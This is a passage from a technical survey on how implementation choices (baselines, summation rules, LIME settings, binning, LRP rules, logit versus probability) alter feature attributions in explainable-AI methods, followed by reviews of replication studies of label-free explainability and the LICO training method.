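Integrated Gradients needs a baseline, say $(a, b)$. On the straight line from there to (2, 3), the gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, which averages $(3+b)/2$. Multiplying by the distance that each feature travels gives

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = \frac{(2-a)(3+b)}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = \frac{(3-b)(2+a)}{2}$$

| Baseline | Attribution to $x_1$ | Attribution to $x_2$ | Sum |
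|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| (0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| (4, 1) | −4 | 6 | 2 |

Changing the baseline alone can therefore rank either feature first or make them tie, and the baseline (1, 1) reverses the gradient's ranking. Every row satisfies completeness, so that check cannot help choose between them. With the black baseline usually used for photographs, a black pixel gets no credit, even if the object in the picture is black, because the pixel does not differ from the baseline. Sarpong and Commey consider a zero baseline almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or average image.

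For this function, Shapley values with a single baseline are the same as Integrated Gradients. KernelSHAP normally fills in missing features from a set of background rows and averages the results. With the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1), it returns (2.5, 3). Replacing the rows with their mean, (0.5, 0.5), can save time, but it changes the result to (2.625, 3.125). This shortcut can also produce impossible inputs. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) avoided it on census data because occupations had integer codes, and an average code would not have matched any occupation.

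Implementations can also use the background rows differently. Suppose that (1, 1) and (2, 3) are the only two rows and are equally common. The usual version of SHAP ignores the link between the features and fills a missing $x_2$ from either row, which gives (1, 1.5). A conditional version uses only rows that match the known features. Since $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 3$ occur only together, either one determines the output, and the attributions are (1.25, 1.25). The usual version ranks $x_2$ first and the conditional version gives a tie, so readers can't tell which ranking to expect if a paper reports "SHAP values" without saying which version it used.

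### Steps, samples and seeds

Software replaces the integral in Integrated Gradients with a sum. With five steps from (0, 0), a left-hand sum uses the gradients at 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the way and gives 2.4 for each feature. A right-hand sum uses those at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% and gives 3.6. The midpoint rule gives exactly 3. For this function, the left-hand and right-hand sums are each off by $3/n$ with $n$ steps. *B-cos Networks* (2022) reports 50 steps, at which the right-hand sum gives 3.06. With only one step, the right-hand sum is gradient times input, (6, 6).

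Toolkits approximate the integral differently. Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, compared their R package with five Python libraries and found that the `deeplift` library uses the midpoint rule, while Zennit and innsight use right-hand sums. Captum lets the user choose. The direction in which a paper writes the integral can also affect an implementation. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, write it from the input to the baseline. The exact value is the same, but a left-hand sum in that direction uses the same points as a right-hand sum from the baseline to the input, so it gives 3.6 instead of 2.4.

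Explanations from methods that use random sampling also depend on the seed. If SmoothGrad adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to both features and averages four signed gradients, $x_2$ ranks first for about 8% of seeds. With 50 samples, this almost never happens.

*SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) is an early study of how much such settings matter on real images. The researchers used 1,735 ImageNet photographs that two ordinary networks and two "robust" versions, trained to ignore small changes to pixels, all classified correctly. They varied one setting at a time and measured how much the heatmaps and three scores for them changed. One score, localisation error, measures how badly the heatmap picks out the main object. For a single image, the standard deviation of this error was about half its mean for the ordinary networks and a third for the robust ones.

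Explanations of the robust networks varied 2.4 times less on average across the three scores. Some of the sensitivity therefore comes from the network, whose gradients can change sharply between neighbouring inputs. LIME, which hides whole patches instead of changing pixels slightly, did not give consistently steadier heatmaps for the robust networks.

Some explainers search for a heatmap step by step, so the number of steps is another setting. Bansal and colleagues tested Meaningful Perturbation, which searches for a small region that lowers the predicted class's score when blurred and runs for 300 steps by default. The search settled after about 10 steps on the robust networks, but on the ordinary networks the heatmap kept changing with the number of steps.

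### LIME's neighbourhood

The $\sigma$ in LIME's distance weights, called the kernel width, sets the size of the neighbourhood LIME describes. Suppose LIME draws the copies for our example from the training data's distribution, in which $x_1$ averages 4, $x_2$ averages 1 and both have a standard deviation of 1. After weighting, the copies centre on a point between the training average and the input. Each feature's coefficient is the other feature's value at that point. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the point is close to the input and LIME returns (2.78, 2.22). With $\sigma = 2$, it is closer to the average and LIME returns (1.67, 3.33), which reverses the ranking. These values are for an unlimited number of copies, so more sampling would not remove the difference.

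LIME's library also has a `discretize_continuous` setting, on by default, that sorts each continuous feature into quartiles and fits the linear model to indicators of whether a copy falls in the same quartile as the input. Suppose each feature takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 equally often, so that every value is its own quartile, and we ignore the distance weights. With the setting off, LIME returns slopes of (1.5, 1.5). With it on, LIME compares copies where $x_1 = 2$ with all other copies, does the same for $x_2 = 3$, and returns (1, 3). The slopes describe the effect of one more unit, while the indicator coefficients describe the effect of being in the input's quartile rather than any other. $x_2$ has the higher coefficient because 3 is its top value.

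### A controlled study of binning

Patel tested the effect of binning data before running the explainer. He trained a random forest on the UCI Adult dataset, an extract from the 1994 US census, to predict whether a person earns more than \$50,000. Without retraining the forest, he replaced each age with the midpoint of its bin, using 3, 5 or 10 bins of equal width or of equal numbers of people. He used KernelSHAP and LIME to explain the forest's predictions for the same 120 people under all six binnings and with the original ages. He turned off LIME's own binning so that it would not affect the comparison.

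Both explainers are random, so he first measured how far the attribution to age moved between runs with different seeds when nothing else changed. The median was 0.00036 for KernelSHAP, in units of probability, and 0.00226 for LIME, in its own units. KernelSHAP's median change under binning was larger than this noise in all six cases, by a factor of 2.4 to 59. LIME's was larger only with three bins. With five or ten bins, someone comparing two single LIME runs could not have told the effect of binning from the effect of the seed. (Patel used the same seeds before and after binning, so a change smaller than the noise is small but still real.)

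The median overlap in the top three features was complete in every condition, although with three bins of equal width, age moved by at least one place for 80% of people under KernelSHAP. At most 5.8% of people changed predicted class. Yet for between 45% and 94% of people, depending on the binning, the predicted class stayed the same while KernelSHAP's attribution to age changed by more than nearly all the changes caused by the random seed alone. A developer who checked only accuracy after adding the bins would have missed this.

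Patel also proves that KernelSHAP on the binned pipeline gives exactly the same attributions as KernelSHAP on the original forest with both the person's age and the background ages binned. KernelSHAP's attributions therefore shift because the forest receives binned ages, not because the method malfunctions. Similarly, in the running example, if a data-cleaning step rounds $x_1$ from 2 to 2.5, KernelSHAP with a zero baseline changes from (3, 3) to (3.75, 3.75), which is correct for the value $f$ now receives. LIME has no such equivalence, because it fits a line in the original ages to a function that jumps between bins.

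KernelSHAP is complete, so any change in the output has to appear in some feature's attribution, whereas LIME can absorb it in the constant term of its linear model. Patel accepts that this may explain part of the difference between the two methods. The study also covers only one feature, one dataset and one kind of model, so it gives no reason to expect factors of 2.4 to 59 elsewhere.

### What counts as one feature

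Suppose a dataset stores $x_2$ as two columns, $u = 1$ and $v = 2$, whose sum is 3. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline now returns 3 for $x_1$, 1 for $u$ and 2 for $v$. The function hasn't changed, but $x_1$ now ranks first instead of tying with $x_2$. Categorical features are often split this way, because many models need one column per category. Patel's forest received 106 columns for 12 features, and occupation alone would have had 15 separate attributions. He gave the explainers the 12 features and converted them to columns inside the model. If LIME alters the separate columns independently, it also creates people with two occupations or none.

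For photographs, the number of superpixels plays the same role. Bansal and colleagues used the insertion score to compare its effect with that of LIME's seed. This score measures how quickly the class probability rises as the highest-scoring pixels are added to a blank image. The standard deviation of the average score over the dataset was 130.5 times larger when they varied the number of superpixels than when they varied the seed.

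This ratio overstates the difference for a single image. Averaging over 1,735 images shrinks independent random errors by a factor of about 42, while changing the number of superpixels can shift the scores of many images in the same direction. So even when a paper's average score has low variance, a second team may get a different heatmap for a given photograph.

Occlusion has a similar setting, the size of the patch. Bansal and colleagues placed a tennis ball 84 pixels wide on a blank background and got empty heatmaps with patches 5, 17 and 29 pixels wide, because the network could still recognise what was left of the ball. With a 19-pixel ball, the highlighted area grew with the patch until it was larger than the ball. A good patch size depends on the size of the object, which the user does not know in advance.

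### Logit or probability

Let $x_1x_2$ be the logit of one class and $2x_1$ the logit of the only other class. The gradient of the first logit is (3, 2). The gradient of a probability involves every class:

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x} = P_c \sum_{k \ne c} P_k \left( \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} - \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x} \right)$$

Here it is about (0.10, 0.21), so $x_2$ ranks first. Increasing $x_1$ raises the scores of both classes, so most of its effect cancels out. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the same relation for Grad-CAM before its final ReLU. The heatmap for a probability is a weighted sum of the differences between the chosen class's logit heatmap and those of the other classes, which removes regions that support another class.

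A logit also contains information that has no effect on the prediction. If we subtract $2x_1$ from both logits, every probability stays the same, but the gradient of the first logit becomes (1, 2). *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) exploits this by adding the same term to all the logits of an image classifier. The probabilities and the heatmaps based on them did not change, but the heatmaps based on logits became badly distorted.

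When the network is nearly certain, the factor $P_cP_k$ is close to zero, so the gradient of a probability almost vanishes. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) favours probabilities in general but, for this reason, suggests that Grad-CAM may do better with logits. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found nearly the opposite in its tests, where methods related to Grad-CAM tended to score better with probabilities and methods related to Integrated Gradients with logits. Neither choice is a safe default, and a team reimplementing a method cannot guess which one a paper used.

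### Grad-CAM's layer and enlargement

Grad-CAM can run on any convolutional layer. Suppose the inputs $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 3$ are two cells of a single feature map. The gradients of the score are 3 and 2, so the map's weight is their average, 2.5, and the heatmap is (5, 7.5). Suppose a later layer combines the two cells into one with the value 6. Its weight is 1 and it covers both positions, so the heatmap is (6, 6). The heatmap from the earlier layer ranks $x_2$ above $x_1$, while the one from the later layer ranks them equally.

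Software then has to enlarge the heatmap. Stretching (5, 7.5) to four pixels by copying gives 5, 5, 7.5, 7.5. Linear interpolation gives 5, 5.63, 6.88, 7.5 under one common convention for aligning the pixels and 5, 5.83, 6.67, 7.5 under another. If a user outlines everything above 5.5, the outline covers two pixels after copying and three after interpolation. A metric that measures overlap with an object would give different scores, even though the colours may look much the same.

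### Rules for passing credit backwards

Some explainers replace the ordinary gradient calculation with special rules for each type of layer, so their results can depend on how a programmer wrote the network as well as on the function it computes. LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion avoid this because they use only the network's outputs. The plain gradient and Integrated Gradients also avoid it, because networks that compute the same function have the same gradients.

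Guided Backprop, a simple rule-based explainer, computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero as they pass back through a ReLU. One network might compute $f(x) = x$ directly and another as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which is equal for every $x$. At $x = -2$ the gradient is 1 in both, but Guided Backprop returns 1 for the first network and 0 for the second, where a negative gradient reaches the only active ReLU. The way a model's code applies ReLU can also change the result. Libraries such as Captum and Zennit change the backward calculation by attaching code to the model's layers. If the model applies ReLU as a function call instead of a named layer, the attached code can miss it, and the user gets an ordinary gradient labelled Guided Backprop.

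Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output and divides it among the units of the layer below, then repeats this down to the input. If unit $i$ sends $x_i w_{ij}$ to unit $j$, whose total before activation is $z_j$, the simple rule gives unit $i$ the share

$$\frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j} R_j$$

of the credit $R_j$. The shares become unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, so there are several variants. The ε-rule adds a small constant to the denominator. The α-β rule divides the positive and negative contributions separately and weights them by α and β, which sum to 1.

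LRP's rules can give different results at a skip connection, which adds a layer's input to its output. If one branch contributes 5 and the other −3, for a total of 2, the simple rule assigns them 5 and −3. The α-β rule assigns them 2 and 0 with α = 1, or 4 and −2 with α = 2. The name "LRP" alone could refer to any of these rules, and different layers may follow different ones. The rules also cover only weighted sums, so LRP cannot explain $x_1x_2$ until somebody decides how to divide credit between the two factors. If the product is 6, an equal split gives (3, 3) and giving everything to $x_1$ gives (6, 0).

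Batch normalisation causes problems for the same reason. In a trained network, a batch-normalisation layer multiplies each value by a constant and adds another. Suppose it turns $x_1$ into $x_1 + 2$ and $x_2$ into $2x_2 - 3$, and the network adds the results. At (2, 3) the output is 4 + 3 = 7. If a library passes credit straight through the layer, the attribution is (4, 3). If it first rewrites the network as $x_1 + 2x_2 - 1$, the simple rule gives (2, 6). The first result credits $x_1$ with the added constant 2, which does not depend on $x_1$.

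Pahde and colleagues call this kind of rewriting canonization. When batch normalisation directly follows a linear layer, as in VGG and ResNet networks, one can fold its constants into that layer's weights. DenseNet puts a ReLU between batch normalisation and the next linear layer, so Pahde and colleagues first swap the batch normalisation and the ReLU, using a ReLU with a shifted threshold. They found canonization generally beneficial, though how much depended on the network and on which aspect of explanation quality they measured. *Software for Dataset-wide XAI*, the 2021 paper that presents Zennit, compares it with other libraries and lists it as the only one that offered canonization. At that time, two teams could have run LRP on the same ResNet with the same named rules and obtained different heatmaps if only one of them had canonized it.

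DeepLIFT applies similar rules to the difference between each unit's value on the input and its value on a baseline. Its two main rules for activations can give different results. Take $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3) again, written as $x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, with a zero baseline. The Rescale rule gives (1, 0), the same as Integrated Gradients. The RevealCancel rule, which considers positive and negative changes separately, gives (½, ½), the same as Shapley values. DeepLIFT can therefore give either answer depending on the rule used, and Sundararajan and colleagues considered the choice between these answers partly subjective.

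### Signs and scaling

Many programs process the attributions before displaying or scoring them. Integrated Gradients returned (−4, 6) with the baseline (4, 1). Taking absolute values gives (4, 6), setting negative values to zero gives (0, 6), and rescaling the values to run from 0 to 1 gives (0, 1). The last two methods make $x_1$ look irrelevant even though it had a strong negative effect. Dividing each heatmap by its own maximum also hides differences in scale between inputs, since (3, 3) and (0.03, 0.03) both become (1, 1).

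*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark* measured how taking absolute values affected its scores. The scores of gradient methods consistently depended on this step, while those of basic methods related to Grad-CAM were largely unaffected. A benchmark that treats every explainer's output the same way may therefore favour some explainers.

### Telling errors from choices

If the gap between two programs' results shrinks as both take more steps or samples, it comes from approximation. For example, results of 2.4 and 3.6 might both approach 3. A gap that remains may come from a bug in one program or a legitimate difference in settings. The best way to tell which is to match the settings and compare both results with a hand calculation from the published definition, using a small case.

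Such a test has to use varied settings. For example, a programmer coding Integrated Gradients might multiply the average gradient by $x_i$ instead of $x_i - x'_i$. A test with a zero baseline won't reveal this mistake, because the result is still correct. With a baseline of (1, 1), the program returns (4, 4.5) instead of (2, 3). These values sum to 8.5 instead of 5, so a completeness check reveals the mistake.

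Koenen and Wright ran the most systematic comparison of this kind. They generated 1,600 small untrained networks from 32 designs, applied each explainer to 16 random inputs per network, and treated differences of up to one millionth as rounding. The plain gradient and gradient times input matched in every library. So did most of the LRP and DeepLIFT results, once the team had allowed for a different rule for average pooling. They traced the remaining differences to specific causes:

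| Explainer | Where libraries differed | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | `deeplift` and innsight | midpoint or right-hand sum |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | `deeplift` and innsight, by up to 0.001 | rounding in networks with saturated activations |
| DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT over baselines | `shap` and innsight | treatment of max-pooling layers |
| LRP, α-β rule | iNNvestigate and innsight | treatment of constant terms |

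Koenen and Wright reduced the last conflict to a network with one input that computes $x - 0.25$, so its output at $x = 1$ is 0.75. With α = 1, innsight credits the input with 0.75 and iNNvestigate credits it with 1. By their definition, 0.75 is correct, because a negative constant should not count among the positive contributions. They think iNNvestigate probably includes it. But LRP's simple rule also gives 1, which is the amount $x$ adds to the output. Koenen and Wright describe the difference as one of interpretation, and it is hard to call it a bug without an agreed definition of the rule.

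This is good evidence for the implementation view in cases where two teams use the same explainer. Once the rules and settings matched, independently written programs produced almost identical explanations, and the exceptions had identifiable causes. However, the networks were shallow and had no batch normalisation or skip connections, so the comparison doesn't show that libraries agree on the networks where rule-based explainers have the most trouble.

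The worked example mostly favours the specification view. More computation will not reconcile explanations that use the baselines (0, 0) and (1, 1), or explanations of a logit and a probability, because they answer different questions. Patel's results are split between the two views. KernelSHAP correctly explained a different input, while LIME's changes with five or more bins were no larger than its noise. But it is hard to think of a question about a loan or an X-ray whose answer depends on how LRP treats a negative constant or how DeepSHAP treats max pooling. The implementation view explains these choices better, and the sensible remedy is to agree on a convention.

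### A reporting checklist

On either view, papers should report their settings. Sarpong and Commey propose a list of ten items to report, R1 to R10, for any study that uses additive attributions. The last column of the table below shows the list filled in for Integrated Gradients on $x_1x_2$.

| Item | What to report | Entry for the example |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | model, input and the output explained | $x_1x_2$ at (2, 3), raw output |
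| R2 | what counts as a feature, and any processing for display | two numbers, signed, no scaling |
| R3 | baseline or background data | (1, 1) |
| R4 | what "absent" means, or how the inputs are altered | absent features are set to 1 |
| R5 | path or sampling scheme, with its size | straight line, 200 steps |
| R6 | axioms satisfied and not satisfied | completeness, linearity and symmetry hold; small changes are not described |
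| R7 | approximation error, seeds and variance | error of 0.005 per feature, no randomness |
| R8 | whether the attribution changes when the model is scrambled | replacing the product with $x_1 + x_2$ gives (1, 2) |
| R9 | a measure of faithfulness and one of stability | resetting $x_1$ or $x_2$ to 1 lowers the output by 3 or 4; raising $x_1$ by 0.1 gives (2.2, 3.1) |
| R10 | known weaknesses that apply | ranking depends on the baseline |

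A reader could reproduce (2, 3) from these entries and see why it conflicts with the gradient's (3, 2). When two explanations disagree, Sarpong and Commey suggest first confirming that both explainers use the same output and features, then comparing their baselines and definitions of absence, and then measuring the approximation error. A conflict counts as substantive only if none of these checks explains it. The gradient and Integrated Gradients conflict because the gradient has no baseline, while the conflict between 2.4 and 3.6 is explained by approximation error.

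The list has gaps. R5 covers the number of steps but not the summation rule. With five steps from (1, 1), a left-hand sum gives (1.8, 2.8) and a right-hand sum gives (2.2, 3.2), although R7 would at least show that neither is accurate. More seriously, none of the ten items mentions the propagation rule for LRP, the layer for Grad-CAM, or the name and version of the software. Two people could fill in every item identically for the network $x - 0.25$, even adding that they used the α-β rule with α = 1, and one could still report 0.75 and the other 1.

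A version number takes little space and lets a reader look up settings that the paper leaves out. *Feature salience* (2026) reports using the default values of Captum 0.7.0 for four explainers, which is brief but precise. *B-cos Networks* lists more settings, including a default "kernel size" of 4 for LIME. Without the code, a reader might take this for the kernel width in LIME's distance weights or for a setting of the algorithm that divides the image into superpixels.

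## What replication studies of explanation methods found

A replicator who finds a setting missing from a paper will usually look for it in the paper's code. But some papers come without code, and some come with code that does something the paper doesn't describe. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collected 92 documented conflicts between papers and code, mostly in AI research. Of these, 42 came from issues that users had filed on GitHub and 50 from published replication reports.

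They sort the conflicts into three types. In a difference, the code does something other than what the paper says. In a paper omission, the code contains an important step that the paper leaves out. In a code omission, the paper describes a step that the code lacks. Their percentages imply these counts:

| Type | GitHub issues | Replication reports |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 30 | 21 |
| Paper omission | 4 | 25 |
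| Code omission | 8 | 4 |

Omissions in the original papers come up much more often in the replication reports. This may be because replicators have to match the published numbers, so they notice when a paper leaves out a step.

The definition of a conflict is rather narrow for explanation methods. It excludes bugs, default settings that differ from the paper's but that the user can change, and minor numerical details such as a small constant in a denominator. In LRP, however, such a constant is the difference between two named rules.

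Documented conflicts between papers and their code are probably only a small part of the total. Baumgärtner and Gurevych confirmed 129 conflicts in 20 papers on language and vision after language models had searched for more, though they chose these papers from a collection already known to have conflicts. The best of the 22 language models they tested found 46.7% of the 92 original conflicts, and paper omissions were the hardest type to find. A search by such a model that finds no conflict is therefore weak evidence that the paper and code match.

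Two papers on explanation have each been replicated by two separate teams. These paired replications are especially useful because a result that both teams obtained is less likely to come from one team's mistake. However, all four teams were at the University of Amsterdam and had small computing budgets. Two of the reports come from the ML Reproducibility Challenge, which invites participants to reproduce papers from leading conferences. Replicators generally choose papers that interest them and that they have the resources to run. Their reports show how replications go wrong, but they can't be used to estimate a failure rate for the field because the papers aren't a random sample.

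### Label-free explanations: the method

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, adapted existing explainers to encoders. An encoder turns an input into a list of numbers called its representation. None of these numbers stands for a class, so there is no obvious single score to explain. Their solution is to compare the representation of the input $x$ with the representation of an altered input $\tilde{x}$:

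$$g_x(\tilde{x}) = f(x) \cdot f(\tilde{x})$$

An ordinary explainer can then explain $g_x$. For example, suppose an encoder computes $f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1, 2x_2)$ and the input is (1, 1). The representation is (1, 2), so $g_x(\tilde{x}) = \tilde{x}_1 + 4\tilde{x}_2$, and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline returns (1, 4). Swapping the two numbers in the representation would not change this result, which is desirable because their order is arbitrary.

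The paper also adapts methods that score training examples instead of features. Loss-based methods estimate how much the model's error on an input would change if a training example were removed from the training set. Representation-based methods score training examples by how closely their representations resemble that of the input.

The main tests used three encoders, trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), heartbeats (ECG5000) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). To test feature scores, Crabbé and van der Schaar replaced the highest-scoring features with a baseline and measured how far the representation moved. Replacing these features should move it further than replacing random ones. To test example scores, they checked how often the highest-scoring training examples had the same label as the input.

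### Two reruns of the label-free experiments

Pariza, Pal and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] Reproducibility Study of "Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models"*, and Langezaal, Belleman and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, both used the original code. They fixed small faults, such as a missing import, and retrained the models. An error in the shared code could therefore affect the original results and both replications.

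| Claim | Pariza and colleagues | Langezaal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| High-scoring features matter most to the representation | held on MNIST and ECG5000, only partly on CIFAR-10 | held on all three datasets |
| High-scoring training examples resemble the input | held | held |
| Heatmaps for single units of a "disentangled" encoder are hard to interpret | held, but not after a change to training | held |
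| Encoders trained for different tasks have different explanations | held | held |

The two teams disagree less about the first claim than the table suggests. On CIFAR-10, both got curves that looked different from the published ones. Pariza and colleagues found that the explainers did not reliably beat random removal, so they called the claim partly reproducible. Langezaal and colleagues report in their results that Integrated Gradients and Gradient Shap (which averages gradients over random baselines) beat random removal, but they write in their discussion that all three explainers did. They also told the original authors that only Integrated Gradients truly matched the paper. The teams may have had similar results and judged them differently.

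Crabbé and van der Schaar replied to both teams, suggesting that the retrained CIFAR-10 encoder had different weights from theirs. Neither team tested this, which would have required running the code on the original weights. If the suggestion is right, the code did not cause the discrepancy, but the claim becomes narrower, because feature scores would beat random removal for only some trained versions of the encoder.

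The numbers agree best for the fourth claim. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained three encoders on MNIST, one to reconstruct images, one to remove noise and one to fill in missing parts, and took a fourth from a digit classifier. They then correlated the explanations of each pair of encoders. The values in the table are averages over five training runs.

| Pair of encoders | Features: original | Pariza | Langezaal | Examples: original | Pariza | Langezaal |
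|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct, denoise | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Reconstruct, fill in | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Denoise, fill in | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Reconstruct, classify | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Denoise, classify | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Fill in, classify | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

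The feature correlations differ by at most 0.02 across the three studies, even though each team trained its own encoders. This is good evidence that the averages are reproducible, but not that the heatmap for any particular digit is.

The original paper also concludes that the classifier stands out from the other models in which training examples are important, but not in which features are. The claim about training examples is less secure than the verdicts suggest, because in Pariza and colleagues' results the reconstruction encoder correlates as weakly with the denoising encoder as with the classifier (0.09 in both cases).

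The result for features may depend on the explainer. The feature correlations above come from Gradient Shap. When Langezaal and colleagues used Integrated Gradients, the first three encoders had correlations of 0.43 to 0.47 with each other but only 0.35 to 0.42 with the classifier. The standard deviation across runs was as high as 0.07, so this gap may be due to chance.

Langezaal and colleagues recommend Integrated Gradients over Gradient Shap, partly because its average correlation was higher (0.406 against 0.379). This is a poor reason, because an explainer that always returned the same heatmap would have a correlation of 1.

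Their other reason is compute time. The original authors had told them that Gradient Shap needed less, but they measured 3.6 GPU hours for Gradient Shap and 3.4 for Integrated Gradients. However, the Integrated Gradients run reused already-trained models, and the Gradient Shap run probably included training. In the experiments on disentangled encoders, Pariza and colleagues found that Gradient Shap needed less compute time, taking 5 and 10 GPU hours on the two datasets, compared with 8 and 28 for Integrated Gradients.

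### Disentangled encoders and new datasets

The third claim concerns variational autoencoders (VAEs), which learn to compress an image and reconstruct it. In a disentangled VAE, each number in the representation, called a latent unit, is supposed to track one property of the image, such as size or position. A setting called β controls how strongly training encourages this. Crabbé and van der Schaar found that increasing β did not consistently make the heatmaps of different units more distinct. The rank correlation between β and the similarity of the heatmaps was −0.15 on MNIST, a slight trend towards more distinct heatmaps, and 0.43 on dSprites, a set of simple shapes, where the heatmaps became more similar.

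Langezaal and colleagues upheld the claim that raising β does not reliably help, but their plots looked quite different from the published ones, and the settings that produced the most distinct heatmaps also differed. The original authors replied that VAEs are extremely unstable and difficult to seed. The original paper also reports 20 runs per setting, but the code performed five. The claim is easier to reproduce than most because noisy results rarely contradict it.

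Pariza and colleagues obtained results similar to the paper's, then added a training penalty for large differences between the attributions of neighbouring pixels. With this penalty, the MNIST heatmaps became more distinct as β increased, and the team concluded that the third claim does not generalise to these models. This is better seen as an extension than as a failed replication, because the original paper had suggested controlling heatmaps in this way.

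The same team tried the feature test on two more datasets. The result held on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, but not on Cora, a graph of citations between academic papers, where the explainers did not reliably beat random removal. The team also changed how the test removes a pixel on MNIST, making the mask or the baseline depend on the pixel's original value. None of the paper's four patterns then appeared, including the advantage over random removal, so the first claim holds on MNIST for a black baseline but not for every baseline.

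### LICO: a training method for better heatmaps

Lei, Li and colleagues (2023), in *LICO*, propose a way to train image classifiers so that existing explainers such as Grad-CAM produce better heatmaps. It relies on the text encoder of CLIP, a model trained on images and text together, to supply information about how classes relate to each other. For example, a husky should be closer to a wolf than to a flute. LICO adds two penalties to the usual classification loss:

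$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} + 10\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MM}} + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{OT}}$$

The manifold-matching penalty, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MM}}$, encourages the images in a training batch to have the same pattern of similarities as the text for their classes. For a batch of $B$ images with features $F_1, \dots, F_B$, the similarity of images $i$ and $j$ is

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(-D(F_i, F_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{s=1}^{B} \exp(-D(F_i, F_s)/\tau)}$$

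where $D$ is a distance and $\tau$ is a number learned during training. The same formula gives the similarities for the text, and the penalty grows as the two sets of similarities diverge.

The optimal-transport penalty, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{OT}}$, matches the network's feature maps for a single image to the pieces of a text prompt at the lowest total transport cost. The prompt consists of the class name and several learned "context tokens", which are strings of numbers that take the place of words.

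Lei and colleagues claim that LICO improves heatmaps and accuracy, and that it works best with both penalties. *Reproducibility study of "LICO"* (Fletcher, van der Klis and colleagues, 2024) and *Reproducibility Study of "Languange-Image COnsistency"* (Bartak, Szewczyk and colleagues, 2024) tested these claims. The public code was too incomplete to run, so both teams wrote most of the method themselves.

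Each table cell gives the result of ordinary training, then the result with LICO. The Grad-CAM score is the insertion score minus the deletion score, times 100. The deletion score measures how slowly the class probability falls as the highest-scoring pixels are removed, so a higher Grad-CAM score is better.

| Measure and data | Lei and colleagues | Fletcher and colleagues | Bartak and colleagues |
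|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%), CIFAR-10 | 95.6 → 95.8 | 93.9 → 93.6 | not tested |
| Accuracy (%), CIFAR-100 | 80.9 → 82.2 | 78.1 → 77.3 | 74.3 → 73.1 |
| Accuracy (%), CIFAR-100 with 2,500 images | 32.3 → 35.5 | 28.5 → 18.6 | not tested |
| Accuracy (%), ImageNet | 76.1 → 76.3 | 49.8 → 48.2 | 82.2 → 81.6 |
| Grad-CAM score, ImageNet | 40.2 → 42.0 | 27.3 → 20.4 | 48.4 → 44.3 |

The ImageNet rows are based on different amounts of data. Lei and colleagues used all of it, Fletcher and colleagues used a fifth of the images, and Bartak and colleagues used 50 of the 1,000 classes. We therefore can't compare the levels across studies, but we can compare the direction of each change. All the changes in the original study are improvements, while all those in the replications are losses.

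Most of the accuracy losses are about as large as the variation between training runs, so they are better evidence that LICO failed to help than that it did harm. The clear exception is training on 2,500 images, where accuracy fell by 9.9 points. Fletcher and colleagues suspect that the original team did something in this experiment that their paper does not describe.

The paper's evidence that LICO improves accuracy is also weaker than its summary suggests. The paper says LICO improved both networks in every experiment with limited data, but its table shows that LICO lowered one network's accuracy from 23.7% to 21.4% with 2,500 CIFAR-100 images. On ImageNet, the larger of the two gains was 0.14 percentage points, or about 70 of the 50,000 validation images. The paper reports the variation between runs for its smaller datasets but not for ImageNet, so readers cannot tell whether this gain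 is more than chance.

Neither replication found an advantage in combining the manifold matching and optimal transport penalties. In the original study, accuracy rose from 76.18% with manifold matching alone to 76.27% with both. Fletcher and colleagues made the same comparison on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, and accuracy fell from 88.0% to 86.8%. In Bartak and colleagues' comparison on their 50 classes, it fell from 82.3% to 81.6%. Fletcher and colleagues did reproduce the paper's finding that manifold matching alone gives better accuracy than optimal transport alone.

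### Does the heatmap test favour fragile networks?

Bartak and colleagues argue that insertion and deletion scores cannot support the claim about heatmaps. The paper that introduced RISE, an explainer that hides random parts of an image, proposed the scores for comparing explainers on the same network. Lei and colleagues instead keep the explainer the same and change the network, so a better score may reflect a change in how the network responds to missing pixels.

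This effect can be large. For example, suppose an image is divided into ten equal patches. Network A relies on one patch, network B relies equally on all ten, and the explainer describes both networks perfectly.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Class probability as patches disappear | falls from 1 to 0 with the first patch | falls steadily from 1 to 0 |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0.50 |
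| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.95 | 0.50 |
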